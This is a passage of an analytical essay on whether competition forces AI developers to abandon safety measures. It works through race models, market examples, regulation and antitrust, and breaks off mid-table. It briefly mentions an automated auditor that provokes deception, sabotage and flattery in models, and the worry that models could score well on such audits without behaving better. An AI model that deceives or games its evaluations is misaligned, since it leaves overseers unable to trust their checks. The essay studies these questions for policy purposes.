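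A third objection is that the money might improve the product more if spent on something else. If $1 million of alignment research improves a product by 1%, and $1 million of ordinary research would have improved it by 3%, then a developer that chooses alignment falls behind even though its product got better. AE Studio answers that alignment research may sometimes be the cheapest way to get a particular improvement. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than saying alignment research is useful.

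AE Studio also cites o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, as evidence that better reasoning can improve safety. OpenAI reported that o1 did about four times as well on a difficult jailbreak test. But in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. This difference suggests that much of o1's improvement came from OpenAI's safety training.

In a follow-up essay, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, AE Studio compares alignment with solar power. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and less than $0.30 today, and in many places they are now cheaper than fossil fuels. The essay lists ten recent papers in which alignment methods improved performance. Several are mainly about getting better answers to maths problems, which developers would want anyway. Another is about reducing the alignment tax of RLHF, so it assumes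 the tax is positive. One reader worried that if governments subsidised alignment research, as AE Studio recommends, companies would relabel their ordinary research to get the money.

The solar comparison is a better argument for falling alignment taxes than for negative ones. People had to pay for expensive solar power for decades before it became cheap. AE Studio concedes that not every alignment technique will have a negative tax, so a developer would still have to decide what to do about the rest.

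### Is competition pushing developers towards alignment?

*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that developers are already competing to make their models better aligned. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites evidence from Petri. This automated auditor puts a model in realistic situations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour, and another model scores the results. Over 2025, the scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply at Anthropic and also improved at Google and OpenAI, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether".

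A falling score doesn't show that competition caused the fall. Developers might have improved their models because of their own beliefs, fear of regulation or better research tools. Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed the audits as the first alignment measure his team could steadily improve. Having such a measure makes progress easier, but models might learn to do well on the audit without behaving better elsewhere. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

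The exception, xAI, matters more for the argument about competition. It gained ground on OpenRouter in the same year with its cheap coding model. If customers strongly preferred aligned models, a developer that fell behind on alignment should have lost business and hurried to catch up. xAI's customers may not have known or cared about the audit scores.

In Anthropic's version of the optimistic argument, which it calls a "race to the top", a successful developer that takes safety seriously can make safety a selling point, and its rivals then have to match it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, responded in April 2025 with *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, a post in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He agreed that customers can force developers to fix some faults. OpenAI's chief executive had just promised fixes after users complained about ChatGPT's behaviour. Investors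 notice visible faults too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in 2023 after an advert for its chatbot contained a factual error.

But Adler thought that pressure to be safer was far from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. Anthropic often presents its published safety framework as an example that others followed, yet Meta took 17 months longer to publish one. Even visible faults can be hard to fix. When Adler tested ChatGPT for excessive flattery in May 2025, after the promised fixes, he called the results "extremely weird".

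If the world is safe only when every developer is safe, then the developer slowest to adopt safety methods matters most, and a selling point that leads only four developers out of five to adopt them doesn't solve the problem. This is a serious objection to relying on competition for safety, but it gives little support to the strict claim that any alignment tax loses under competition, because the four developers in this example adopted the safety method and stayed in business.

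### Which kinds of safety do customers pay for?

Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, argued that intense competition pushes people to cut corners on safety and could make them sacrifice any other value that gets in the way of winning. A critic replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that competition often does the opposite. People pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and the companies that make them advertise their safety. The critic agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but because of an externality, meaning that the harm from an unsafe AI system falls partly on people who are neither its developer nor its customers. Without that externality, the critic thought, AI safety wouldn't be a big problem.

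A selfish developer, like the fish farms deciding on filters, will accept a tax only up to its own share of the harm prevented. Suppose a safety check costs $1 million a year and prevents an expected $20 million of harm. If the developer and its customers would suffer 10% of that harm, the check saves them $2 million and is worth keeping, provided they understand the risk. If they would suffer only 2%, it saves them $400,000, and the developer drops it even though everyone together loses a net $19 million. The break-even share is 5%. If researchers cut the cost to $100,000, the break-even share falls to 0.5%, so the developer can have reason to keep the check even when nearly all the benefit goes to strangers.

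The critic's argument is strongest for the worst disasters. A company worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so if its product did $1 trillion of damage, the owners would bear at most 1% of it. As the possible damage grows, the owners' share shrinks, so a purely financial calculation would include a smaller fraction of the benefit of preventing it.

Dafoe answered that he and the critic meant different things by safety. The critic meant the safety of customers, which helps sell a product, while Dafoe meant the safety of the developer and perhaps the world. He suggested treating safety as a residual, the part left after counting everything that also helps a developer win. On this definition, the gains from RLHF count as performance, and only the tenth technique, which makes the product less valuable, counts as safety.

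Both sides can point to good evidence because Rinehart and AE Studio mostly describe safety that customers want, while people who worry about competition mostly describe the residual, meaning safety that isn't a selling point. Competition won't reward residual safety, by definition, because any safety that became a selling point would count as performance. But the definition doesn't determine how large the tax from residual safety is, and a 1% tax is a much smaller problem than a 30% tax.

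Dafoe also denied that externalities were necessary. A competitor may give up its own safety if doing so sufficiently improves its chance of winning. Suppose two equally matched developers are competing for a contract worth $100 million. Skipping some tests would raise one developer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, worth $10 million, but would also expose it to an expected loss of $5 million. Both skip the tests, so each still has a 50% chance of winning but now carries the added risk. This can happen without endangering outsiders, though each developer harms the other by reducing its chance of winning.

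He measures competitive pressure by how much an extra unit of effort improves the chance of winning. The pressure is strong when rivals are close and weak when one is far ahead or when luck decides the result. If skipping the tests had raised the chance of winning by only one percentage point, the gain would have been $1 million, and a selfish developer would have kept the tests. Like the externality argument, this account predicts that developers will drop some safety methods and keep others.

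Another reader pointed out that car makers took decades to include seat belts by default. The critic answered that most buyers hadn't wanted them. In the 1950s, Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, and reportedly only 2% of its customers bought them. Even after the law required belts in new cars, decades passed before most Americans wore them.

A new Ford cost roughly $2,000 at the time, so the belts added a little over 1% to the price. They mainly protected the people in the car, so this is a hard case for the view that safety sells whenever it benefits the buyer. It supports the critic's view that competition supplies the safety buyers want, though buyers may want very little. It doesn't test Dafoe's claim about contests, because buyers didn't go without seat belts to gain an advantage over other drivers.

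However, the 2% figure measures how many customers would choose to pay extra for belts, not how many would have left if Ford had fitted them to every car and raised its prices by $27. If Ford had faced one rival of equal size and a price elasticity of −3, its market share would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. A company can therefore keep most of its customers after making a safety feature standard, even if almost none of them would pay for it as an option.

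## What if the prize goes to whoever is first?

Suppose the first developer to build some very powerful AI system will earn nearly all the profit, or gain enough power to stop anyone else from building one. A careful developer that finishes two weeks later may get nothing, however loyal its customers are. Kokotajlo's example of a better and cheaper system that loses by arriving 100 days late describes this kind of contest. Such a race supports the strict claim better than price competition does, because healthy margins and loyal customers can protect a developer for years if safety checks add 1% to its costs, but they don't protect it if those checks make it finish second.

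A short delay lowers a developer's chance of winning more when the race is close. Suppose two developers are racing and neither knows who is ahead. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from six months behind the other to six months ahead, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one developer runs a two-week safety test, the delay changes the outcome only if that developer would otherwise have won by less than two weeks. Two weeks is about 4% of the twelve-month range, so the developer's chance of winning falls to about 46%. If the gap could be up to G months either way, a delay of d months lowers the chance of winning by d/(2G).

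| Possible gap between the developers | Chance of winning after a one-day delay | After two weeks | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two years either way | 49.9% | 49% | 46% |
| Up to six months either way | 49.7% | 46% | 33% |
| Up to one month either way | 48% | 27% | 0% |
| Exactly level | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the developers would otherwise finish at the same moment, a one-day delay loses the race, just as a one-cent cost loses every sale in Bertrand's model. In the other rows, the chance of winning falls in proportion to the delay until it reaches zero. If the prize is worth $100 billion, losing even four percentage points of that chance means losing about $4 billion on average, far more than most safety tests cost to run.

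The same delay does more damage when there are more rivals. If five developers are each equally likely to finish at any time in the same year, a two-week delay cuts one developer's chance of finishing first from 20% to about 16%, a loss of almost a fifth. With only one rival, the developer would lose about a thirteenth of its chance.

### How many rivals are there, and what do they know?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

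A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If all n teams choose the same s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x ÷ μ, and each extra win is worth e × s to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it x ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance when:

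s = μ ÷ (n × e)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. With μ = 1 and two teams that are complete enemies (e = 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. But if skill counts for twice as much (μ = 2), two such teams both choose full safety. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore identifies more teams and greater enmity as dangers, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

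Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous too. If two complete enemies know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.3, because if it chose more, the other team could drop all safety and win. With μ = 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. With μ = 2, it rises from zero to about 42%, because some teams now learn they are nearly level.

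*Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this result. Developers who learn about their rivals may compete less if they find that they are far apart, or cut corners if they find that they are close. The paper also finds that, under most conditions, races in which a small lead has a larger effect on the chance of winning are at least as dangerous as other races.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a large tax, with each unit of safety lowering a team's score by a full unit. With a small change, their model can test the strict claim. Suppose full safety lowers the score by t units instead of one, and the two teams are still complete enemies with μ = 1. If they know nobody's skill, including their own, both choose full safety whenever t is 0.5 or less. If they know each other's skill, the leader cuts safety only when its lead is smaller than t, and the average chance of disaster is t − t²/3,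 which is 67% when t = 1, about 19% when t = 0.2 and 1% when t = 0.01. A smaller tax therefore makes disaster much less likely, consistent with the graded claim. Teams give up safety completely only when they know they are exactly level.

### Can a developer be far enough ahead to be careful?

A developer that knows it is at least a month ahead can delay for two weeks and still win. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how a developer might get an advantage like this. Each player in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a player with twice its only rival's performance wins two-thirds of the time. The winner collects a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster. A disaster harms every player, and they all pay for their computing whatever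 happens.

In one of their examples, performance grows with the square root of the computing power a player devotes to it. If one of two equal players moves 1% of that computing power to safety, its performance falls by about 0.5% and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 49.9%. A player that spends nothing on safety can't get the prize, because it is certain to cause a disaster if it wins.

Jensen and colleagues then lowered the price of computing for one player but not its rival. As the favoured player's price approached zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approached 100%. The rival could no longer compete seriously, so the favoured player could both win and be safe.

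A small advantage can have the opposite effect. If better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, a developer whose costs fall modestly will improve performance faster than safety. Helping a weaker developer catch up can also backfire in these conditions, because closer competition leads both to cut corners on safety. So it isn't enough for a careful developer to be slightly ahead.

The result for large advantages depends on the prize staying the same however good the winning system is. If better performance also earned more money, even an unchallenged leader would have a reason to spend less on safety. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims by computer under many combinations of assumptions but did not prove the claims, so there may be exceptions.

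### Can competition make developers wait too long?

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms that can each release a finished AI product immediately or spend one period testing it. Nobody knows whether the products are safe, and they may share the same flaws, perhaps because the firms use similar methods. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

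Suppose a product has a 52% chance of being unsafe. For a firm with no competition, a safe product would earn $100 million per period, and an unsafe one would cost $100 million in liability. Releasing the product without testing would then lose the firm $4 million on average in the first period, or $2 million each if two firms release and share the market. If testing finds every flaw, the two firms would earn the most in total if both waited. But each also has to consider the larger market share it could gain by releasing first.

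| Market share the first firm keeps | Do the products share the same flaws? | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | $4.8 million | Both release early, whatever they expect the other to do. |
| 60% | No, their flaws are independent | $2.3 million | Each releases early only if it expects the other to. |
| 55% | Yes | $2.4 million | Each releases early only if it expects the other to. |
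| 53% | Yes | $1.4 million | Both wait, whatever they expect the other to do. |

In the first row, the gain is 10% of a $100 million market, multiplied by the 48% chance that both products are safe. Shared flaws increase the gain because they make it more likely that both products are safe and the firms have to split the market. In the middle rows, fear of missing out is enough to cause a premature release, because a firm that expects its rival to go early would lose only $2 million by doing the same. In the last row, both firms accept a whole period's delay without any agreement, because they would gain too little by going first.

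If testing misses some flaws, competition can cause too much delay. Suppose the products share the same flaws, there is a 60% chance they are unsafe, testing catches three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first firm keeps 55% of the market. A firm that goes first makes an average of $2 million over the two periods, while its rival learns from the result and makes $18 million. If both wait, each makes about $6.9 million. So neither will go first, although together they would make $20 million if one did and less than $14 million if both waited.

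Choi and colleagues found that premature release is most likely when the danger is moderate and the first-mover advantage is large. As the danger rises, each firm starts waiting for the other to experiment, and eventually neither would release early even if they cooperated. "Too much delay" here means more delay than would maximize the firms' combined profits. When an unsafe product would do great harm to the public, society may be better off if both firms wait.

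Their model is about mistakes a firm can reverse. An unsafe product does damage for one period, and then its owner withdraws it. If the first release could cause a permanent catastrophe, nobody could learn from the result.

### Why would anyone join a race that they expect to lose money on?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom". When more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger fraction of those resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

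Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put illustrative numbers on a similar race, in which every developer has its own computers. With two developers, each spends 11% of its computing on making its AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four, they are 95% and 81%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the other assumptions to fit it, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

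Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if there are enough firms, they keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda, who works at the policy school UChicago Harris, explains in the school's account (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had raced, so it might as well try to win.

Suppose ten equal firms are competing for a prize worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $30 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, each firm has a 7% chance of winning safely, worth $7 billion, and an expected loss of $9 billion, so each would be $2 billion better off if nobody raced. But if one firm withdraws and this lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 29%, that firm gives up the $7 billion and still expects to lose $8.7 billion, so it is better off staying in.

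This is a better explanation of why a company might join a race it fears than A. Nobody's suggestion that developers fail to see the danger. But it doesn't follow that the company must drop every safety method. In the example, withdrawing costs $7 billion and saves only $0.3 billion. A safety method that cost $0.2 billion and lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would save the company $0.3 billion, so even a selfish company would use it.

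### Do rivals slow down if one developer does?

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly and safely should cause its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. A rival has less reason to hurry if it knows it won't fall as far behind. If this is right, the race example exaggerates how much a two-week delay hurts a developer, because it assumes the other developer keeps going at the same speed.

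Gan finds that the reaction depends on the size of the prize and the number of developers. Let Π be the value of the prize and B the value that each developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Starting from an equal race, if one of N developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when:

Π ÷ B > N × (N − 2)

With two developers, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what a losing developer keeps, and with five, more than fifteen times. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A promise to be careful may therefore work well between two leaders but badly in an industry with many developers.

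Rivals also need to be able to see that a developer has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point. If each takes too long to find out, both may race forever, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival responded. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

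A later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and restart. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within a safety limit, which rises steadily as safety research improves. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, but only 5% if they stayed within the limit. They would then make more by staying within it if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5% a year.

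At low levels of danger, the only equilibrium in this model is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels there are two equilibria, one where both firms race and one where both stay within the limit. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Hiding new abilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which gives each a reason to hold back. AI developers can also change their plans when a rival changes speed, so the later models seem to fit their situation better, as long as no single release decides the race.

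### Does any race model make every delay fatal?

In Gan's model, each month of lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by the same factor. In the main example, a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. The strict claim would require the first to arrive to be certain to win, which the model approaches only as this factor grows without limit. With any finite factor, a short enough delay makes almost no difference.

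In this example, a safety method that uses 1% of a developer's computing delays that developer very little. Gan calculates that moving one percentage point of computing out of capability research delays the finish by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. With three equal developers, this lowers the careful developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 33.2%. Gan chose the strength of the first-mover advantage to produce a particular racing speed rather than measuring it. But even if a one-year lead multiplied the odds of winning by 100, the careful developer's chance would still be about 32%.

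In Gan's example, finishing a month earlier raises each developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%, mostly by improving its odds of winning. A developer would therefore accept a month's delay if that raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by slightly more than the same proportion. That chance is only 25% in the example, so a month's delay would have to raise it to about 25.7%, and a one-day delay would have to raise it by only about 0.02 percentage points. A developer would refuse even a very short delay that did not improve safety, but might accept a long one that prevented a likely disaster.

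More productive safety research can lead developers to race faster, which offsets some of the gain in safety. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement would be lost.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes closer to the strict claim. In its winner-take-all race, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when the players deploy their systems, because the risk appears in everyone's payoff and cancels out. Suppose any developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that would hurt everyone equally. A developer that waits while its rival deploys still faces that 20% chance and also loses the prize.

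However, this reasoning assumes that the delay doesn't make the system any safer. If two weeks of testing would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, the risk would depend on which developer wins and would no longer cancel out. The developer would have to weigh a ten-point cut in the risk when it wins against a four-point fall in its chance of winning, from 50% to 46%. If it values winning safely at 100, losing safely at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, rushing is worth 0.5 × 80 − 20 = 20. Testing is worth 0.46 × 90 − (0.46 × 10 + 0.54 × 20) = 26, so the developer should test.

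So none of these models supports the strict claim that every tax above zero loses, unless the rivals are exactly level or the smallest lead decides the race. But they do show that a delay of a few months could greatly reduce a developer's chance of winning a close race, even if it could easily afford a 20% increase in its costs.

### Has being first given anyone a lasting lead?

Demirer and colleagues found that the most used model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months. If being first brought in an extra $100 million a month until a rival caught up, and a two-week delay shortened that period by two weeks, the delay would cost about $50 million. That is a substantial cost, but the developer could try again with its next model.

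OpenRouter's rankings show which models customers use on one marketplace, which doesn't directly measure which developer is technically ahead. They also cover ordinary product releases, not a system so powerful that its owner could stop everyone else. Frequent changes of leader suggest that no release so far has settled the contest, but they may also mean that the developers are close together. If a decisive prize did appear, a short delay would be more likely to lose it in a close race.

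A future lead might last longer for several reasons. Choi and colleagues describe an argument by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra that AI could make a lead reinforce itself. A developer with better models can use them in its research and so build the next model faster. More users can provide more data for improving a model, and customers may find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. Rising training costs could also reduce the number of developers that can afford to compete.

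The evidence for these effects is mixed. Choi and colleagues cite work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright suggesting that data may give a leader little advantage if rivals can get the same data or if extra data soon stops helping. Automated research is harder to dismiss, because a developer can keep its best models for its own use. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that a country months behind might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from this view.

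But faster research doesn't by itself make a lead longer. Suppose two developers follow the same path and one starts three months later. The follower's research gets the same speedup from AI as the leader's, three months later, so the follower still finishes three months behind. The gap in ability can grow enormously in the meantime. In Gan's main example, the path from automated programming to an AI that outperforms top human experts in every field takes 18 months, and the first half takes about 15 of them. A developer three months behind is therefore only about halfway when the leader finishes.

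Whether that lead becomes permanent depends on what the leader can do in those three months. It might win customers who won't switch, use its system to sabotage its rivals, or earn enough to buy most of the available computers. But it might lose its advantage if its methods leak or other developers work them out. Gan considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and the incentive to race for the prize disappears.

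A permanent lead would make the prize much larger, but a short delay would still hurt a developer's chances less than a long one. If the gap between two developers could be up to six months either way, a one-day delay would lower the chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points. With a $10 trillion prize, that loss would be worth about $27 billion, so a developer might refuse to wait even a day unless the benefit was very large.

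*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people expect and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. If so, a developer that skips a two-week test to protect its lead may gain much less than two weeks, because its rival can skip the same test.

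## Can regulation make every rival pay the same cost?

A developer loses little by running a two-week test if its rival has to run it too. The strict claim assumes that no law or agreement binds every rival, and the example of two firms selling identical answers shows how heavily the claim depends on that assumption.

When only one firm ran the one-cent safety check, it lost every customer. If a law makes both firms run it, the price settles at $1.01 instead of $1.00, and they split the customers equally, just as they would if neither ran the check. Customers pay the extra cent, which comes to $1 million a year on 100 million batches. A 20-cent check would raise the price to $1.20, and the firms would still split the market equally. So the strict claim can be true only of costs that some but not all rivals pay.

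The result is similar when customers have favourites. At a price elasticity of −3, each firm's most profitable price was $1.50, and a firm lost about 2% of its profit if it paid for the check and its rival didn't. If both pay, and every customer still buys from one of them, each charges $1.51 and keeps its margin of 50 cents. Both firms could shrink a little if some customers buy less at the higher price, but neither would fall behind the other. In a race, if both developers must run a two-week test, both are delayed by two weeks and each still has a 50% chance of winning.

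The same rule can still cost one rival more than another. The cost of checking every answer grows with a firm's sales, but a safety report costs roughly the same for any firm. If reporting costs $25 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $250 million. This is one reason people distrust large developers that ask for regulation. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), complained in September 2026 of companies "asking for barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring less of small firms. Utah's HB 286, an AI safety bill that failed in 2026, would have put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI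 Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What does a rule need to work?

A rule has to cover every serious rival, because any firm it leaves out becomes the lower-cost firm in Bertrand's model. Someone also has to be able to catch firms that cheat, and the penalty has to outweigh what they gain by cheating.

If one of the two firms secretly switches off its check, it can charge just under $1.01, take all 100 million batches and make about $1 million a year. With a one-in-five chance of getting caught, it would still come out ahead unless the fine was more than $5 million. In general, a fine deters cheating when:

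chance of detection × fine > gain from cheating

In a race, the gain from skipping a test can be far larger. With a $100 billion prize and rivals up to six months apart, skipping a two-week test was worth about $4 billion. At the same chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter this, which few developers could pay. A regulator might do better to prevent the gain, for example by forbidding a release until an inspector confirms that the developer ran the test.

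Some safety methods are easier to inspect than others. An outsider can test a filter by sending it dangerous questions, but can't easily tell from a finished model how carefully its developer trained it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's analysis of his plan, *AI Pacing Agreements*. Such evaluators could catch cheating that no outside test would reveal.

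### Would safety rules cost the United States its lead over China?

A country can make foreign developers follow its rules when they sell to customers there. If every model sold in the United States had to run the one-cent check, a Chinese developer selling there would pay the cent too. But it could skip the check on models it sold elsewhere or built for its own government, a gap that worried Christiano.

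Scott Alexander estimated the disadvantage in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a big company to do similar work, which is 0.1% of the low end of the $25–75 billion range he used for training GPT-6, then a future model. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. He added 1% for the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

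Alexander also estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. If training costs rise by 2%, the largest model that American developers can afford falls from 10 times the size of China's best to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02). If equal percentage changes in computing power always change the lead by the same amount of time, the lead shrinks by three to six days.

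His percentages depend on how much a developer spends. Anthropic's 2025 figures imply total costs of about $12.6 billion, half of Alexander's lower estimate for a single training run. Testing at $25 million would be 0.2% of Anthropic's total, and the tenfold adjustment would make it 2%. His 1% may therefore be too low for a company of that size, but it is roughly the right order of magnitude. The adjustment is the least certain part of the estimate, since it comes from informal advice and nobody measured the delay.

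The essayist Rohit Krishnan focused on this weakness in his reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agreed with most of Alexander's points but argued that a company can't separate compliance from the rest of its work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, yet Krishnan thinks the department slows the business by far more than that. Safety rules could similarly slow each round of research and discourage talented young engineers from joining. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

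Krishnan gives no estimate of the slowdown, and he accepts that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers are worth it. But his argument depends on how large the slowdown is relative to the American lead. If American developers are 18 months ahead and rules make them 10% slower than their Chinese rivals, the rivals gain a tenth of a month every month and catch up after 15 years. If the lead is only three months, they catch up in two and a half years. With a 2% slowdown, even a three-month lead would last more than 12 years.

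These calculations are based on steady progress. Krishnan points out that if AI systems start to improve themselves and the race is close, every month could matter. He also doubts Alexander's prediction that China will be content to follow. The head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has said he believes in superintelligence, and China's government can redirect money quickly when it sees an opportunity. Still, Krishnan thinks the effect of safety rules on the race depends on the rule and on how AI develops, and that most current proposals don't yet seem burdensome enough to leave the United States behind.

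Alexander concedes that ten separate rules, each costing 10%, might change the outcome of a close race, but he argues that chip exports matter far more. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If the government allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China, the United States would add only about twice as much.

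He also thinks safety rules could help the United States. California's SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their model weights, and the same protection keeps out Chinese spies. Krishnan doubts this would help much, because developers already guard weights worth billions of dollars and he sees little sign that China's progress depends on stealing them.

Neither writer offers much support for the strict claim. Only one side pays Alexander's 2% tax, and even on Krishnan's account it would change the winner only in a close race or with a much larger hidden cost.

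An agreement that included China could remove the disadvantage. Amodei made this the last and hardest step of his plan, after coordination among companies in democratic countries. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* called his proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware.

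### Can a weak rule make AI less safe?

A rule can also fail to cover the firm that supplies a product's main component. For example, a hospital's AI tool may be one company's general-purpose model that another company has trained further. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two such firms. The general-purpose developer first chooses how much performance and safety to build into its model. The downstream firm then adds more of each and sells the finished product. Each firm pays for its own improvements, and they share the revenue in fixed proportions. Before they start, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose model, the finished product or both.

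In a simplified example that leaves out performance, each point of safety brings in $1 million of revenue, which two firms split equally, and a firm that adds x points pays $10,000 times x². Without regulation, each firm stops at 25 points, because another point would cost it more than the $500,000 it would receive.

| Rule | Points added by the general-purpose developer | Points added by the downstream firm | Final safety | General-purpose developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
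|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| The finished product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| The general-purpose model must reach 50 and the finished product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

In the second row, the general-purpose developer knows that the downstream firm must reach 40 points whatever happens. It therefore adds no safety of its own, saving $6.25 million and losing only $5 million in revenue. The downstream firm raises safety to 40 points and stops, because going further would cost more than it earned. Without the rule, the firms would have exceeded 40 points, so the minimum has made the product less safe.

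In the third row, both firms do better than they did without regulation. Each had been adding too little safety because it paid the full cost of its own safety work but received only half the revenue. Under a rule that binds both, each firm can be sure that the other will also add more safety.

Laufer and colleagues proved that a weak rule can backfire in this way across a broad class of cases where costs rise with the square of effort. The rule backfires only when its minimum is no higher than the level of safety the firms would have reached without it, and never when it applies only to the general-purpose developer. Regulators therefore have good reason to include the companies that build general-purpose models.

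The danger applies only to safety that the firms would have provided anyway. Residual safety, in Dafoe's sense, would earn the firms nothing in this model, so neither would provide any without a rule, and a weak minimum couldn't reduce it. The model also has only one general-purpose developer, so it doesn't show how regulation affects competition between several.

### Can developers agree to share the cost themselves?

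Developers could try to get the same result without a law by agreeing to all run the check. A shared cost is harmless to them because their customers have no cheaper alternative, but antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to eliminate such alternatives.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those that fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead warns that courts could readily see a joint pause in AI development as a restriction on output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he had assessed four ways of arranging a pause that Jide Alaga and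 Jonas Schuett had proposed.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
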